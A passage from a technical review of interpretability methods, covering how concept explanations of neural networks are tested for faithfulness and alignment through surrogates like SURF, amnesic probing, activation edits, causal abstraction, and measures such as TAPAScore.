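When the importances are random, ICE's surrogate still agrees with the network on the top class 100% of the time, because it never uses them. SURF's surrogate still agrees 97.5% of the time, but its probability error rises from 0 to 0.862. Comparing only top classes would therefore miss most of the effect of randomizing the importances, even with a good surrogate.

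ConceptSHAP scores the random explanation far better than the perfect one. The perfect explanation's 9% agreement can't be due to missing information, because SURF's simple formula gets every top class right from the same concepts, so the surrogate's training must have failed to find a solution that existed. In the random case, the trained network reached 97.6% agreement, but its average score error was 168.2, compared with 3.17 for SURF's surrogate. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the ConceptSHAP surrogate with a different objective, agreement was about 6% for all three explanations. A trained surrogate's result evidently depends on its training as well as on the explanation.

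SURF had to give the perfect explanation a perfect score, because that explanation has exactly the form that SURF's surrogate is designed for. Passing the check is therefore only a minimum requirement, but the older measures didn't meet it.

### The ResNet-50 benchmark

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods that discover concepts without labels. Besides ICE, ConceptSHAP, MCD and a sparse autoencoder, they tested three others:

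- **CRAFT**, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), factorises the activations of image crops and can split a concept into sub-concepts by going back to an earlier layer.
- **HU-MCD**, which Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues present in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, uses MCD's arithmetic but finds its concepts in image segments produced by a separate segmentation model.
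- **CDISCO** obtains its directions from a singular value decomposition, another way of factorising the activations.

Each method had five concepts per class, except the sparse autoencoder, which learned the same total, 505 latents, but shared them among all 101 classes. The last column of the table shows how closely the surrogate's ranking of all the classes matches the network's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

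| Method | Same top class | Probability error | Score error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 | 3.40 | 0.002 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 | 3.28 | 0.005 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 | 3.19 | 0.068 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 | 3.33 | 0.093 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 | 2.60 | 0.145 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 | 1.97 | 0.149 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 | 1.04 | 0.366 |

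Five of the seven methods match the network's top class more than 90% of the time, yet Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none is faithful. Even the best, the sparse autoencoder, misplaces almost a fifth of the probability on average. Four of the methods have a score error at least as high as the 3.17 of the completely random explanation in the earlier check.

CRAFT shows how a surrogate can have both high agreement with the network and a large error. A surrogate that spread its probability almost evenly over 101 classes would give each about 0.01. If the network gave its top class 0.89, the error would be about 0.88, even if the surrogate always ranked the same class highest. CRAFT's scores may be too small in this way.

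One reason could be that CRAFT's importances are not meant as weights. Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices, which measure how much of the output's variation is due to each concept. Suppose the output is 3·c₁ + c₂, and the two concepts vary independently and by the same amount. Their shares of the variance are then 0.9 and 0.1. These shares are correct, but using them as weights gives an output of 1 instead of 4 when both concepts equal 1. SURF counts this error as unfaithfulness. For MCD and HU-MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the weights from the classifier's final layer. The ranking therefore partly reflects whether a method's importances are in the right units. But units can't explain all of CRAFT's error, because its rank correlation is only 0.068, and rescaling all the scores equally would not change that.

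The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other image classifiers. MCD did better on a network that predicts attributes of faces, where its surrogate matched 96.6% of the attributes and the sparse autoencoder's matched 81.9%. On a network that estimates people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network's estimates by an average of 3.67 years, and CDISCO's by 32.6 years.

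Adding concepts doesn't reliably help. When Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily, and their gains soon levelled off. Kumar and Ahuja suggest stopping at about that point, since people can keep only a few items in mind at once.

### Limits of the benchmark

Most of these methods find the concepts for a class using only images that the network assigns to that class. But the surrogate has to calculate a score for every class on every image to compare all the outputs, so it has to use the "zebra" concepts to calculate a zebra score for a photograph of a police van. Kumar and Ahuja consider this a main cause of the large errors. The sparse autoencoder avoids it by learning from all the images together. Someone who only wants to know which features of zebra pictures raise the zebra score may not care about this error, but an explanation that fails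 on other images cannot show why the network rejected the other classes.

ICE, MCD and HU-MCD can account for a class's full score if they include the leftover part that their concepts don't cover, which makes them look complete in their own evaluations. Kumar and Ahuja set this part to zero for MCD and HU-MCD because users can't interpret it. It therefore doesn't improve these methods' SURF results, and some of the error in the table comes from leaving it out. However, MCD and HU-MCD also have an advantage, because one of their concepts can contain several directions, so five concepts can give the surrogate more than five numbers per class.

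SURF also covers only the final layer, so it can't show how the network recognised anything in the pixels, which happens in earlier layers. From those layers, the path to the output is no longer a weighted sum, so SURF's surrogate could fail even with the right concepts. Researchers who study sparse autoencoders in the middle of a network usually put the rebuilt activations back into the network and measure how much the output changes. Kumar and Ahuja accept this method for comparing autoencoders, but they argue that the usual units make it hard to tell whether an error is large. They reject tests that delete concepts, because it is unclear how to remove one concept cleanly and the resulting activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

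Finally, SURF scores don't measure alignment. The perfect explanation has zero error because it copies the classifier's final layer, whether or not anyone can name its concepts. It explains the label "police van" by a large value along the classifier's police-van direction, which gives no information about windows, wheels or blue lights. MCD and HU-MCD also have similar probability errors, 0.426 and 0.384, but people recognize their concepts at very different rates. When Grobrügge and colleagues asked 41 people to match a highlighted image region to one of five concepts, participants chose correctly 31% of the time with MCD and 70% with HU-MCD.

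### Using readers as surrogates

Simulatability tests replace the formula with people, who study examples of a model's predictions with explanations, then predict its output on new inputs without explanations. Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT this way. For a classifier that tells huskies from wolves, people who had seen CRAFT's explanations correctly predicted 95.5% of the classifier's answers in the last of three sessions, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no explanations. CRAFT also helped people predict the answers of a leaf classifier, but not those of a classifier that distinguishes two kinds of fox.

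These results are consistent with CRAFT's poor SURF score. The participants only had to predict the top class, and they could learn from examples which concepts went with which answer, without calculating anything from the importances. The test shows that an explanation helps people predict the model's answer, which it can do even if its importances can't reproduce the model's scores.

Such studies are expensive, so *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as the readers to compare several ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers. Singular value decomposition did well on several standard metrics, but its concepts were less useful to the language models than those from non-negative matrix factorisation, which came first overall.

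A language model is also such a capable surrogate that it can do the task without the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models only a description of the task and the class names. On several datasets, the models still predicted more than 70% of the classifier's outputs. The classifier was right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so always giving the correct answer would have scored only 50%. The language models must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Adding explanations raised their scores only slightly. In one case, a language model had to predict whether a classifier would label a biography "dentist", "physician" or "surgeon". One explanation linked "dentist" to dentistry and teeth, while another described it mainly by its contrast with professors and scholarship.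 The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

The ConSim researchers had tried to prevent this by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1". The 2026 study showed that this safeguard fails by testing a deliberately empty explanation, whose only concept for each class was the class's real name. From it, the language model could learn that "Class_0" meant "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier recognised surgeons, yet the explanation scored higher than every real method. The study recommends including such an explanation in every test with hidden class names, so that a method gets no credit for merely revealing them. It also recommends using more inputs that the classifier gets wrong, because knowing the right answer doesn't help a reader predict the classifier's output on those.

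## Testing faithfulness by changing a concept inside the model

A surrogate such as SURF's can reproduce a network's scores from a concept the network doesn't use if that concept always occurs with the one it does use in the test pictures. To find out which concept the network uses, researchers have to change one without changing the other. They can do this inside the network by editing the activations after a chosen layer. They then run the remaining layers on the edited activations and compare the new output with the original. An edit that removes a concept is called an ablation.

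### Reading a concept and using it

A successful probe shows that a researcher can read a concept from the activations, but later layers may still ignore it, as with "fever" in the hospital example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a large catalogue of what activations contain, and urges caution in drawing conclusions from it. One reason for caution is that, under certain conditions, probes beat chance even when the labels are noise. Another is that models encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require.

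*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition. In the zebra network, m2 carries perfect information about stripes, but the score doesn't depend on it. For savanna, m1 meets all three conditions. If someone set m1 to 1 for a zebra in a stable, the network would treat the stable as savanna and raise the score to 2.

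### Removing a direction

Suppose **h** is the list of activations and **v** is the direction a probe has found for a concept. The simplest way to remove the concept is to compute

**h**′ = **h** − (**v**·**h** / **v**·**v**) **v**.

The product **v**·**h** multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The fraction is how far **h** extends along **v**, and subtracting that multiple of **v** from **h** leaves **h** with no component along **v**. A probe that reads only that component then gets the same value for every input.

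In the zebra network, **h** = (m1, m2) and the score is 2·m1. A probe with **v** = (0, 1) identifies stripes correctly in all 100 pictures. For a zebra on the savanna, **h** = (1, 1), so **v**·**h** and **v**·**v** are both 1, and removing **v** gives **h**′ = (1, 1) − (0, 1) = (1, 0). The score is still 2, and it doesn't change for the other 99 pictures either, so the output does not depend on the concept. Removing **v** = (1, 0) from the same zebra picture instead gives **h**′ = (0, 1), and the score falls to 0.

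### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a procedure with controls. They applied it to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, and tested whether it uses grammatical properties when it predicts a word. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to check that the property is readable. If the probe does no better than always guessing the most common label, there is nothing to remove.
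2. Remove the property and measure how much worse the model predicts words. One projection is rarely enough, because a new probe can often find the property along other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained one probe after another and removed the directions each one used, until a new probe came within one percentage point of guessing.
3. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations. Any deletion can do damage, so only the damage beyond this counts as evidence that the model uses the property.
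4. Add the correct labels to the edited activations as extra numbers and retrain the final stage. If word prediction recovers, the loss of the property can account for the damage. If it doesn't, the deletion removed something else as well.

In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and it predicted that word correctly 94% of the time. A probe identified a word's coarse part of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy, compared with 32% for guessing the most common one. Removing the part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy to 62%, while removing random directions only cut it to 90%. Restoring the part-of-speech labels raised accuracy to 97%. BERT therefore seems to use parts of speech to predict words.

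By contrast, removing information about either phrase starts or phrase ends left BERT's accuracy at 94%, even though probes detected starts with 85% accuracy and ends with 83%, compared with 59% for guessing. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal reduced BERT's accuracy, although six is a small number for estimating a correlation.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so a test at one layer can't show that a model never uses a concept. Their result may also depend on whether the word to be predicted is hidden. When they hid it, as in BERT's training, removing phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

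### More precise removal

Removing a word's grammatical role, such as subject or object, from BERT's activations meant removing 738 of their 768 directions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but removing 738 random directions reduced it to 12%. Both removals left only 30 directions, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the procedure for three of the six properties with two more precise methods. For each label, Mean Projection finds the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for all other labels, then removes the direction of that difference. It needs only one direction per label, so it removed 41 directions for grammatical role, compared with 779 for the original method in the rerun. LEACE also removes few directions, and has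 been proved to prevent any linear probe from recovering the property afterwards.

The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, its accuracy was 94.1%.

| Method | Grammatical role | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, rerun | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
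| Mean Projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With the original method, random deletion did more damage than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so the results don't show that BERT uses those two. With the newer methods, targeted deletion always did more damage than random deletion. Restoring the labels also worked better with the newer methods. For grammatical role, accuracy recovered to 97% with either of them, compared with 87% with the original.

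The rerun supports the conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but it greatly reduces the estimated effects. The drop in accuracy from removing grammatical role shrank from 85 percentage points to 15 with Mean Projection and 7 with LEACE. Since these two precise methods still differ by about a factor of two, anyone who reports how much a concept matters should also report how they removed it. The effect can also vary widely between words, which an average doesn't show. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy on determiners such as "the" by 68 points with both methods, but didn't lower it at all for verbs.

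Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the test for phrase boundaries. That original result probably depends less on the removal method, because imprecise removal tends to exaggerate damage and the original test found none.

### Concepts that occur together

Even precise methods remove the wrong thing if the labelled examples mix two concepts. Suppose we use Mean Projection to remove stripes from the zebra network, but most of the striped animals in the examples are on the savanna and most of the others are not. The average activations are (0.9, 1) for the 50 pictures with stripes and (0.1, 0) for the 50 without. The difference is **v** = (0.8, 1), which includes a large savanna component. For a zebra on the savanna, the formula then gives **h**′ ≈ (0.12, −0.10), and the score falls from 2 to 0.24, so the network appears to use stripes even though it doesn't.

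Restoring the labels would not reveal the mistake, because after the removal, m1 equals 1.64 times the first edited number plus 0.8 times the stripes label. A retrained final stage could therefore compute savanna exactly and recover every score. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may compensate for the loss of unrelated properties in this way.

Better examples would solve the problem here. With 25 pictures of each of the four kinds, the averages would be (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), and their difference would be (0, 1). This is the correct direction for stripes, and removing it would leave every score unchanged.

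Ablation can also miss a concept that the network does use. For example, the driving model stops for a pedestrian or a red light. When both are present, removing either concept doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough to stop the car. Language models can similarly compensate for deleted components. To show that a concept is irrelevant, a tester would therefore need cases where nothing else could take its place.

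### Why observation doesn't determine the effect of a change

Ablating every candidate concept takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rank the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely their activations vary with the output on ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* why such a ranking can't in general predict the effect of changing a latent.

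Suppose two activations, x1 and x2, are equal on every ordinary input, and the output always has the same value as both. The network might compute the output as x2, but it might also compute it as

x2 + c(x1 − x2)

for any number c. Since x1 − x2 is always 0, all these formulas fit every observation. But if someone raises x1 by 1 and leaves x2 alone, the output changes by c, which could be anything. A probe that predicts the output from x1 has a slope of 1 and so implies a rise of 1. If the network actually computes x2, the true effect is 0.

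Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. If an edit moves activations in a direction that ordinary inputs don't cover, then for a broad class of possible networks, the observations don't determine either the size or the sign of the edit's effect. In their evaluation, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, and typical edits lay almost entirely outside the directions those prompts covered.

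Anyone with access to the network can do better by computing the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change for a tiny change in each activation. One backward pass computes it for a given prompt. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit, entry by entry, and adding up the results predicts the edit's effect. Ablating a latent means subtracting its contribution to the activations at every word where the latent is active.

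Guo and colleagues compared the two kinds of prediction on four language models, using tasks such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A ranking based on observations selected 39 latents for this task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large, so that latent had been suppressing the answer. An explanation that listed latents by rank would therefore put one that hardly matters at the top. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

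The overall results are better evidence. Among ablations that had some effect, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the effect in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and probes did so in 17–35%. The probes' figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of zero counted as a miss. The probes read activations only at the last position in the prompt, and many latents are active only earlier, so a probe predicts that ablating them has no effect. The probes also overestimated the effect of a small step, which for a typical selected latent was only about 3–5% of what the probe's slope implied.

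Gradients predict the effects of small changes to a model's activations. When Guo and colleagues pushed activations by as much as a latent's highest observed value, the predictions still almost always had the right sign. When they pushed five times as far, most predictions were off by more than half their size. Testers can therefore use gradients to choose which latents to test with little compute, but for large edits they have to make the change and run the model.

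### Concepts shared by two runs of a model

Observation is also unreliable for comparing a language model's written reasoning with its internal concepts. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* examines five models that answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing their reasoning. In both runs, the same sparse autoencoder extracted the active latents just before the answer. If the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its direct answer, one might expect the two runs to share many latents and the direct answer to depend on those shared latents.

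The overlap was fairly high but only weakly predicted the effect of ablating the shared latents, measured by the drop in the answer's probability. The researchers split the cases at the median of each. Among cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. The ratio of these figures, called the lift, is 1.08.

Ablating the shared latents as a group lowered the probability of the direct answer far more than ablating equally many latents that were active only in the direct run, which had almost no effect. The difference remained when the researchers matched the sizes of the edits. Ablating the same number of the most active latents had a slightly larger effect than ablating the shared ones, so a latent's strength may matter about as much as whether both runs share it. The amount of overlap, however, is a poor indicator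 of how strongly a particular answer depends on the shared latents.

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* calls this overlap "concept alignment". The term refers to similarity between two runs of one model, not between the latents and human concepts, so the overlap could be complete even if every latent had a misleading label.

### Activations that the model never produces

Kumar and Ahuja also objected that deleting a concept may leave activations unlike any the network normally produces. In the zebra example, Mean Projection turned (1, 1) into (0.12, −0.10), although the network only ever stores zeros and ones. The later layers still compute an output from these numbers, but perhaps not in the way they do for real pictures.

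Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how this can produce a false confirmation. They construct a small network with four activations, followed by three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero, and class B otherwise. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the difference between the average activations of the two classes:

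(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5).

The network now predicts A, as expected, but the first two units, which normally detect class A, output zero. The whole score comes from the third unit, which computes h1 + h2 − h3 − h4 and is never active on natural examples of either class.

Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, moved activations away from their natural distribution. Such a shift is often harmless, for example if it lies entirely in directions that don't affect later layers. Whether it matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim, and they had no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

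In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) made such methods testable by planting extra pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts unless an edit pushed later activations beyond their usual range. They could then switch the pathways off to see which successful edits had depended on them.

When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying edits that worked through a planted pathway. At the point of the edit, these edits tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine edits did.

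Looking at the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later unit to stay within the range it has when the model gives the same answer without an edit, then measured how much of the edit's effect disappeared. When individual units in the pathway had left their usual range, a false success lost more of its effect than a genuine one 82–100% of the time. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to 39–70% on the three larger models, where guessing would give 50%. A more elaborate version of the test helped in only some of these cases.

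Experiments with planted pathways show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on units outside their usual range. In one experiment on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did, but Liu and Chen had deliberately excluded the directions that normally matter most from that search. The test can't reliably detect unusual combinations, so the low figures don't rule them out.

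### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction extends these tests from single concepts to whole algorithms. A researcher uses an invertible function to convert the activations into an algorithm's variables, then swaps a variable's value between two inputs. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible function is allowed, this test can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. Their proof also assumes that every layer can still lead to every possible output and that the network has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables.

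Geiger and colleagues reply that such a match still counts as implementation, though in a minimal sense. The function gives a researcher complete control over the network in terms of the algorithm, which is about all that someone who cares only about a fixed set of inputs could want. But people usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new situations. For example, suppose a child can say whether two shapes are related to each other in the same way as two faces are. If the child really compares the two relations, the same algorithm should also work when arrows replace the faces.

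Some evidence suggests that testing on new inputs can expose an artificial match. When Sutter and colleagues trained their function on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. They regard the perfect match in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting. However, their functions did work on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models. The test inputs therefore have to differ from the training inputs in ways that matter for the claim, and it isn't always obvious which differences matter.

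Another response is to allow only linear functions, which Sutter and colleagues suggest when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant concepts linearly. But *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear functions can also produce false matches. Its example is an imagined language model that chooses "is" or "are" correctly, with an added neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but affects nothing. A researcher then tests the false hypothesis that the subject's gender determines the verb.

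Suppose the activations consist of two numbers. The first is the gender neuron, which has no effect on the output and is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The second is −1 for a singular subject, and the model writes "are" whenever it is positive. The activations are then (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman", and the model correctly writes "is" for both. A researcher then replaces the part of the "man" activations that lies along the direction (1, 1) with the corresponding part from "woman". This adds 2 to both numbers and gives (0, 1), so the model writes "are". Gender appears to have changed the verb, but only because the chosen direction carried a difference in the first number over to the second. Changing the gender neuron alone would have had no effect.

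The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. If a language model does this too, replacing its "carry" variable with the one from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, should change its answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear function slightly more flexible than a rotation, the researchers found a two-dimensional part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that passed this test on new problems. But when they deleted that part, the model still solved 98.8% of additions, compared with 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need those two dimensions to add, though it isn't conclusive, because models can compensate for deletions.

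A second check supported the same conclusion. The researchers moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. For a genuine concept, whether a subject is singular or plural, the activations from natural inputs lay in regions that produced the correct outputs for those inputs. For the false "carry" variable, the inputs were separated along one direction, but the answer changed when activations moved along a perpendicular direction.

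## Testing alignment against human labels and human users

Editing activations can show whether a network uses a quantity, but not whether the quantity means what readers take its name to mean. Removing k1 from the zebra network changes its scores whether k1 bears the name "stripes" or "savanna". To test the name, a tester also needs information about people's concepts. The procedure has four steps:

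1. Decide whose concepts count.
2. Collect inputs that those people have labelled.
3. Find the extracted concepts that match each label.
4. Change one human concept at a time in the input, and check that only the matching extracted concepts respond.

### Whose labels to use

Crowd workers can label concepts such as stripes, but not signs of disease. Testers can also take labels from existing datasets or language models, but Marconato and colleagues warn that these may omit a concept the reader needs or put several meanings under one label. A good result on such labels shows alignment with their source, whose concepts may differ from the reader's.

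They suggest two ways to get personal labels with less work. An explainer can learn from generic labels first and then adjust to a few labels from the actual reader. It can also collect the reader's labels only for the concepts that seem least aligned, although nobody has a good way to estimate alignment before the labels exist. At a minimum, a tester can have a few intended readers relabel a sample and check where the new labels differ from the dataset's.

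### Why accuracy on the labels is not enough

The simplest test measures how often an extracted concept agrees with the labels. Suppose an explainer for the zebra network reports k1 = m1 + m2 as "stripes", and the tester counts stripes as present whenever k1 is at least 1. This matches the labels on 95 of the 100 pictures and fails only on the five of empty grassland, even though k1 responds to savanna exactly as strongly as to stripes.

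A quantity can match the human labels perfectly and still contain information about something other than the concept. For example, a "fever" quantity might exceed its threshold for exactly the right patients, but be higher among those who came by ambulance. A tester who checks only whether the quantity exceeds the threshold won't see this leakage, but any later calculation that uses the full number can be affected by it.

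### Linear DCI

DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness) is a family of measures of whether each extracted concept is informative about only one human concept. Marconato and colleagues had earlier used a linear version to measure alignment. The tester rescales all values to between 0 and 1, then fits a linear regression that predicts the human concepts from the extracted ones. A penalty pushes unnecessary coefficients towards zero. The absolute values of the coefficients form a matrix with one row per extracted concept and one column per human concept.

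A row scores 1 if all its weight is in one column and 0 if the weight is spread evenly. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the row's shares, using logarithms to the base of the number of columns. With two columns, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.47 and score 0.53. The overall score averages the rows, with larger totals counting more.

The table applies this to three explainers for the zebra network, using 25 pictures of each of the four kinds and a penalty small enough to ignore.

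| Explainer | Extracted concept | Coefficient for savanna | Coefficient for stripes | Row score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | m1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | m2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | k1 = m1 + m2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | k2 = m1 − m2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | m1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | k1 = m1 + m2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All three regressions predict savanna and stripes perfectly, so their accuracy can't distinguish the explainers. The overall scores differ, at 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C.

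The row scores for C, though, make m1 look mixed and k1 look clean, when the opposite is true. After rescaling, k1 equals (m1 + m2)/2, so the regression computes stripes as 2·k1 − m1. Subtracting m1 removes the savanna from k1, but it also gives m1 a coefficient for stripes. The average correctly indicates a problem, but a tester who used the row scores to find the faulty concept would discard m1 instead of k1.

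Marconato and colleagues point out another limitation. A perfect score implies both conditions for alignment, D1 (no mixing) and D2 (a monotonic relationship), but an aligned concept can score badly if the relationship isn't linear. Suppose a person rates the redness of objects from 0 to 1, and the extracted value is that rating to the tenth power. The value depends only on redness and always rises with it, so the concept is aligned. But the value stays near zero for most shades and rises steeply only for the purest reds. If the ratings are evenly spread, the best linear prediction from this value explains only 44% of the variation in redness.

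### Measuring D1 and D2 separately

Marconato and colleagues therefore recommend one measure for each condition. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score, which holds one human concept fixed, changes the others and measures how far the extracted concept moves in the worst case. It then compares this with how far the extracted concept moves when nothing is held fixed.

When stripes are present, k1 is 1 without savanna and 2 with it, so it deviates from its average of 1.5 by 0.5. The deviation is also 0.5 when stripes are absent. When nothing is fixed, k1 deviates from its average of 1 by up to 1, so its score is 1 − 0.5/1 = 0.5. For m1, the deviation is 0 once savanna is fixed, so the score is 1. Unlike the rows of linear DCI, this measure detects the mixed concept in explainer C.

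For D2, they suggest taking pairs of values of a human concept and checking whether the pairs that are furthest apart for the person are also furthest apart in the extracted concept. Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of two lists, measures the agreement. The check detects the "fever" quantity that measures distance from 37 °C, because 35 °C and 39 °C are far apart for a doctor but receive the same value.

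Comparing distances is stricter than D2, however. Suppose three objects have redness 0, 0.6 and 1, and the extracted values are the tenth powers of these, 0, 0.006 and 1. The person sees a larger gap between the first two objects than between the last two, but in the extracted values the second gap is larger. The rank correlation of the three distances is therefore only 0.5, even though the values are in the same order. Correlating the ranks of the values would give 1, so it is the better choice for a concept with a single scale.

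All these measures fail when human concepts affect each other. In the heated-metal example, a well-aligned "colour" quantity should change with the temperature. If the tester lets the colour change, the measure may count this correct response as mixing, but holding the colour fixed requires metal that is still grey at 800 °C. Linear DCI has a related problem, because its regression can use the colour quantity to help predict temperature. Marconato and colleagues know of no existing measure that handles such cases. A tester can at least paint the metal to check that the "temperature" quantity does not depend on colour.

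### Matching several latents to one label

Sparse autoencoders pose another difficulty because they may split one human concept among several latents. For example, Klotz and colleagues note that "striped belly" may correspond to one latent for stripes and another for bellies. Their matching procedure, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), treats each latent as either active or inactive on each picture.

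FBMP first selects the latent that best matches the labelled pictures, preferring latents that are rarely active on other pictures. It then sets aside the labelled pictures that this latent covers and looks for the latent that best matches the rest. The selected latents form a group, which counts as active on a picture if any of them is. FBMP stops when adding another latent no longer improves the group's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of active pictures that have the label) and recall (the share of labelled pictures that are active).

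Suppose 10 of 100 pictures show a striped belly. Latent A is active on six of these and on no others, so its precision is 1, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 score is 0.75. Latent B is active on the remaining four and on one picture without the label. Together they cover all ten with one false positive, which raises the F1 score to 0.95. A latent that was active on all ten but also on 15 others would have an F1 score of 0.57.

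Klotz and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents, trained on the activations of two image networks, CLIP and DINOv2. The labels came from CUB, which has bird photographs with 312 attributes, and COCO, which has everyday scenes with 80 kinds of objects. Groups of up to three latents consistently matched the labels better than single latents.

Having more latents also makes it more likely that one matches a label by chance. Even an untrained autoencoder with random weights matched the labels better as its number of latents grew. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. Any comparison between sizes needs this correction.

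### Changing one attribute in a picture

A latent can match a label by responding to something else that usually appears with the labeled attribute. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image-editing model to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute. In 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, the edit replaced one attribute with another, for example a plain breast with a spotted one. In 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes, it removed one kind of object.

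Making clean edits is hard. People rejected 36% of the object removals that had already passed an automatic check, mostly because part of the object was still there. For the birds, people reviewed only the pairs that the automatic check had flagged, and a later blind review suggested that about 10% of the unflagged pairs were faulty.

The resulting measure, TAPAScore (Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score), uses the groups of latents that FBMP has matched to each attribute. For each pair, a group gets +1 if the edit switches it on, −1 if it switches it off and 0 if nothing changes. The score is

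TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the average for the attribute that the edit adds and Δ_rem the average for the one it removes. Suppose the groups for added attributes switch on in 50% of pairs and off in 5%, so that Δ_add is 0.45. If the groups for removed attributes switch off in 40% and on in 10%, Δ_rem is −0.30 and the TAPAScore is 0.75. The maximum is 2 for the birds and 1 for the everyday scenes, where nothing is added.

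The score was near zero for untrained autoencoders, as it should be. A common alternative, which measures the similarity among pictures that activate a latent, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones.

Larger autoencoders sometimes matched the labels better but responded worse to the edits. When TopK, a common type, was trained on CLIP's activations for bird pictures, its matching score kept rising up to 2,048 latents, while its TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the TAPAScore eventually fell for three of the four types tested, though for one of them only at 4,096 latents. With so many latents to choose from, the matching procedure evidently picks some that follow a concept's context rather than the concept itself. The decline was much milder with DINOv2, and one type did best on the bird edits at the largest sizes. Klotz and colleagues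 recommend moderate sizes, but the best size clearly depends on the network and the type of autoencoder.

A high TAPAScore could also come from latents that respond to any edit. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups for *unedited* attributes switched on or off. This happened in 12% of cases for everyday scenes and 21% for birds. They consider these figures low, but 21% is a substantial departure from D1, even if faulty edits caused part of it.

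### Labels written by language models

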